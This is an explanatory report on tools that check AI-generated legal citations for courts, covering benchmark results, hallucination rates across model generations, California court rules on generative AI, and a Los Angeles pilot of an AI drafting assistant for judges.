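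Free tools can already match citations to real cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes several from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the CourtListener database. Anyone can paste in a citation to see whether the case exists, and software developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Neither tool determines whether a case supports the argument, which Hicks says still takes "a careful read".

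More ambitious systems use a language model as an agent that chooses its own searches and next steps. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built one and published their results in June (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). Their agent keeps a record of every citation, quotation and legal point, and marks each one correct, hallucinated or pending. It can search a legal database, open an opinion or search the web, and it updates the record after each action. It takes at most 30 steps.

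### Which errors the software misses

To test such systems, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short passages containing 4,499 citation instances, 1,107 of them false. Most of the passages came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers altered some of the citations themselves, so they knew which ones were false. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a case had decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

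The table shows how several systems did on the 390 passages set aside for testing.

| System | Errors it caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5 without them | 58% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding agent, with search tools | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 67% | 17% |

GPT-5 with search tools caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude's flags were much more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A court would have to decide whether catching more errors matters more than avoiding false flags. For a judge about to sign an order, missing a fake case is worse than looking up a few real ones, so GPT-5's results might be more useful.

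Nearly all the systems with search tools found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Wrong page references were the hardest to catch, and GPT-5 found only 53% of them. This was mainly because the official page numbers for many cases are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, so a court with a subscription could do better.

Real cases cited for points they don't support are a more serious problem, because a judge who misses one may apply the wrong law. GPT-5 caught 83% of these, while weaker models caught only around half. GPT-5 may catch a smaller share in real briefs. In the test passages taken from briefs, the researchers changed the stated holding to make it wrong. In an actual brief, the lawyer may describe the holding accurately but leave out, for example, a sentence that limits it to commercial leases, and two judges could disagree about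 whether that is an error.

The benchmark doesn't cover real cases that a later court has overruled. Citators track this, but they usually come with paid research subscriptions. Hicks says the Free Law Project is still building a free one. She also describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Some false flags came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test passages contained 132 correct citations that didn't appear in its search results. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fake, while GPT-5 often searched elsewhere and flagged 25%. In an ordinary batch of filings, far fewer than a quarter of the citations would be false, so a larger share of the flags would be mistaken than in the test.

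Still, a mistaken flag does much less harm in citation checking than in AI detection. A law clerk can look up a wrongly flagged case and confirm within minutes that it exists, but a tenant whose complaint is wrongly flagged as AI-written may never be able to prove that she wrote it herself.

Length is another weakness. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 30% of the test passages, though they had a median of only two citations each. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. A court could pay for more steps, and current models are better than the ones in this test, which used older models than Desai and colleagues did. A good checker might be affordable soon, if it isn't already.

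Citations may still need checking even as drafting software improves. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The early models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations, while the best model from 2024 did so for only 1.2%. The rate rose again to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

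Specialized legal research tools can make mistakes too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial tools that draw on legal databases hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. A law clerk can use such a tool to find an opinion but shouldn't rely on its summary of what the court decided.

Neither a citation checker nor an AI-text detector would catch the false allegation of written notice in the tenant's complaint. The allegation cites no case for the checker to look up, and the detector might correctly flag the complaint as AI-written without finding the false sentence.

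### What courts may do with AI themselves

California's courts may use generative AI, including to screen filings for AI text and false citations, subject to statewide rules. The Judicial Council of California's *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. It required every court that doesn't ban generative AI to adopt a use policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover any use by court staff, and use by judges for tasks other than deciding cases.

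Each policy must contain at least the following terms:

- Staff and judges may not enter confidential or personal identifying information into a public AI system.
- They may not use AI to discriminate unlawfully.
- They must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors in anything they use.
- They must take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content.
- If a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, the court must label it and name the system.
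- They must follow all other applicable laws and ethical rules.

The ban on entering personal information into public AI systems limits how a court could screen filings. A system counts as public if outsiders can see what the court enters or use that material to train AI. Personal information includes the parties' addresses and phone numbers, which a self-represented plaintiff puts on the first page of her complaint. A clerk who pasted that page into a consumer chatbot and asked whether AI wrote it could violate the court's policy, even though anyone can read the complaint at the courthouse. The court would have to use a closed system or remove those details first. The rule defines generative AI as software that produces new content, so it may not cover a detector that only returns a score.

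A separate provision, Standard 10.80, covers judges when they decide cases. Its terms are similar but advisory, and it does not require each court to adopt a policy. Judges should verify AI material, including anything others prepared for them, and should consider disclosing AI use in content for the public. The court's mandatory policy therefore applies when a staff attorney uses Claude to check the citations in a brief, but only the advisory standard applies when the judge does this while writing the ruling.

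SB 574 requires the Judicial Council to revisit that standard. The council could use the review to act on the *Campos* court's recommendation by advising judges to have someone check every citation in a proposed order, whoever wrote it. Proposed orders are usually short, so this wouldn't take long.

It is unclear whether the Santa Clara or San Francisco court runs filings through an AI detector or a citation checker. Santa Clara's rule 10 makes filers responsible for checking AI output, but doesn't rule out checks by the court. Each court must have a policy on generative AI use unless it bans its staff and judges from using the technology, but it is unclear what the two courts' policies add to the statewide minimum.

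### The AI assistant in Los Angeles and Riverside

Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 with an AI tool from the company Learned Hand, and Riverside County was testing it too, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The tool uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to draft orders and write research memos. Judges were using it mainly in civil cases, though documents that CalMatters obtained pointed to possible use in criminal cases.

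Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, calls it a "judicial sous chef" and says judges can trace its statements to their sources. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, thinks an AI-written tentative ruling could influence a judge before she has done her own analysis. Accurate citations wouldn't answer that objection, because a draft can cite only real cases, describe them correctly and still lead the judge to rule for the side with the weaker argument.

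The parties may not know that a judge used the tool, because Standard 10.80 only asks judges to consider disclosing it, even when Learned Hand drafts a ruling. From January, lawyers must tell the court if they have Claude polish even two paragraphs of a motion. The Legislature dropped a disclosure duty for judges from SB 574 in July 2026, but the council could recommend one when it revisits the standard.

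AI may be more useful for finding legal defects in filings than for identifying who wrote them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt collection cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. In 4% of the cases, major defects should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount awarded. When people reviewed such cases, an AI assistant that cited its sources reduced their errors by up to 62% and their review time by up to 34% on the requirements that involved the most searching.

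Default cases are a sensible place for this kind of help. The defendant hasn't responded, so nobody else is likely to point out a mistake before the judge signs the judgment.
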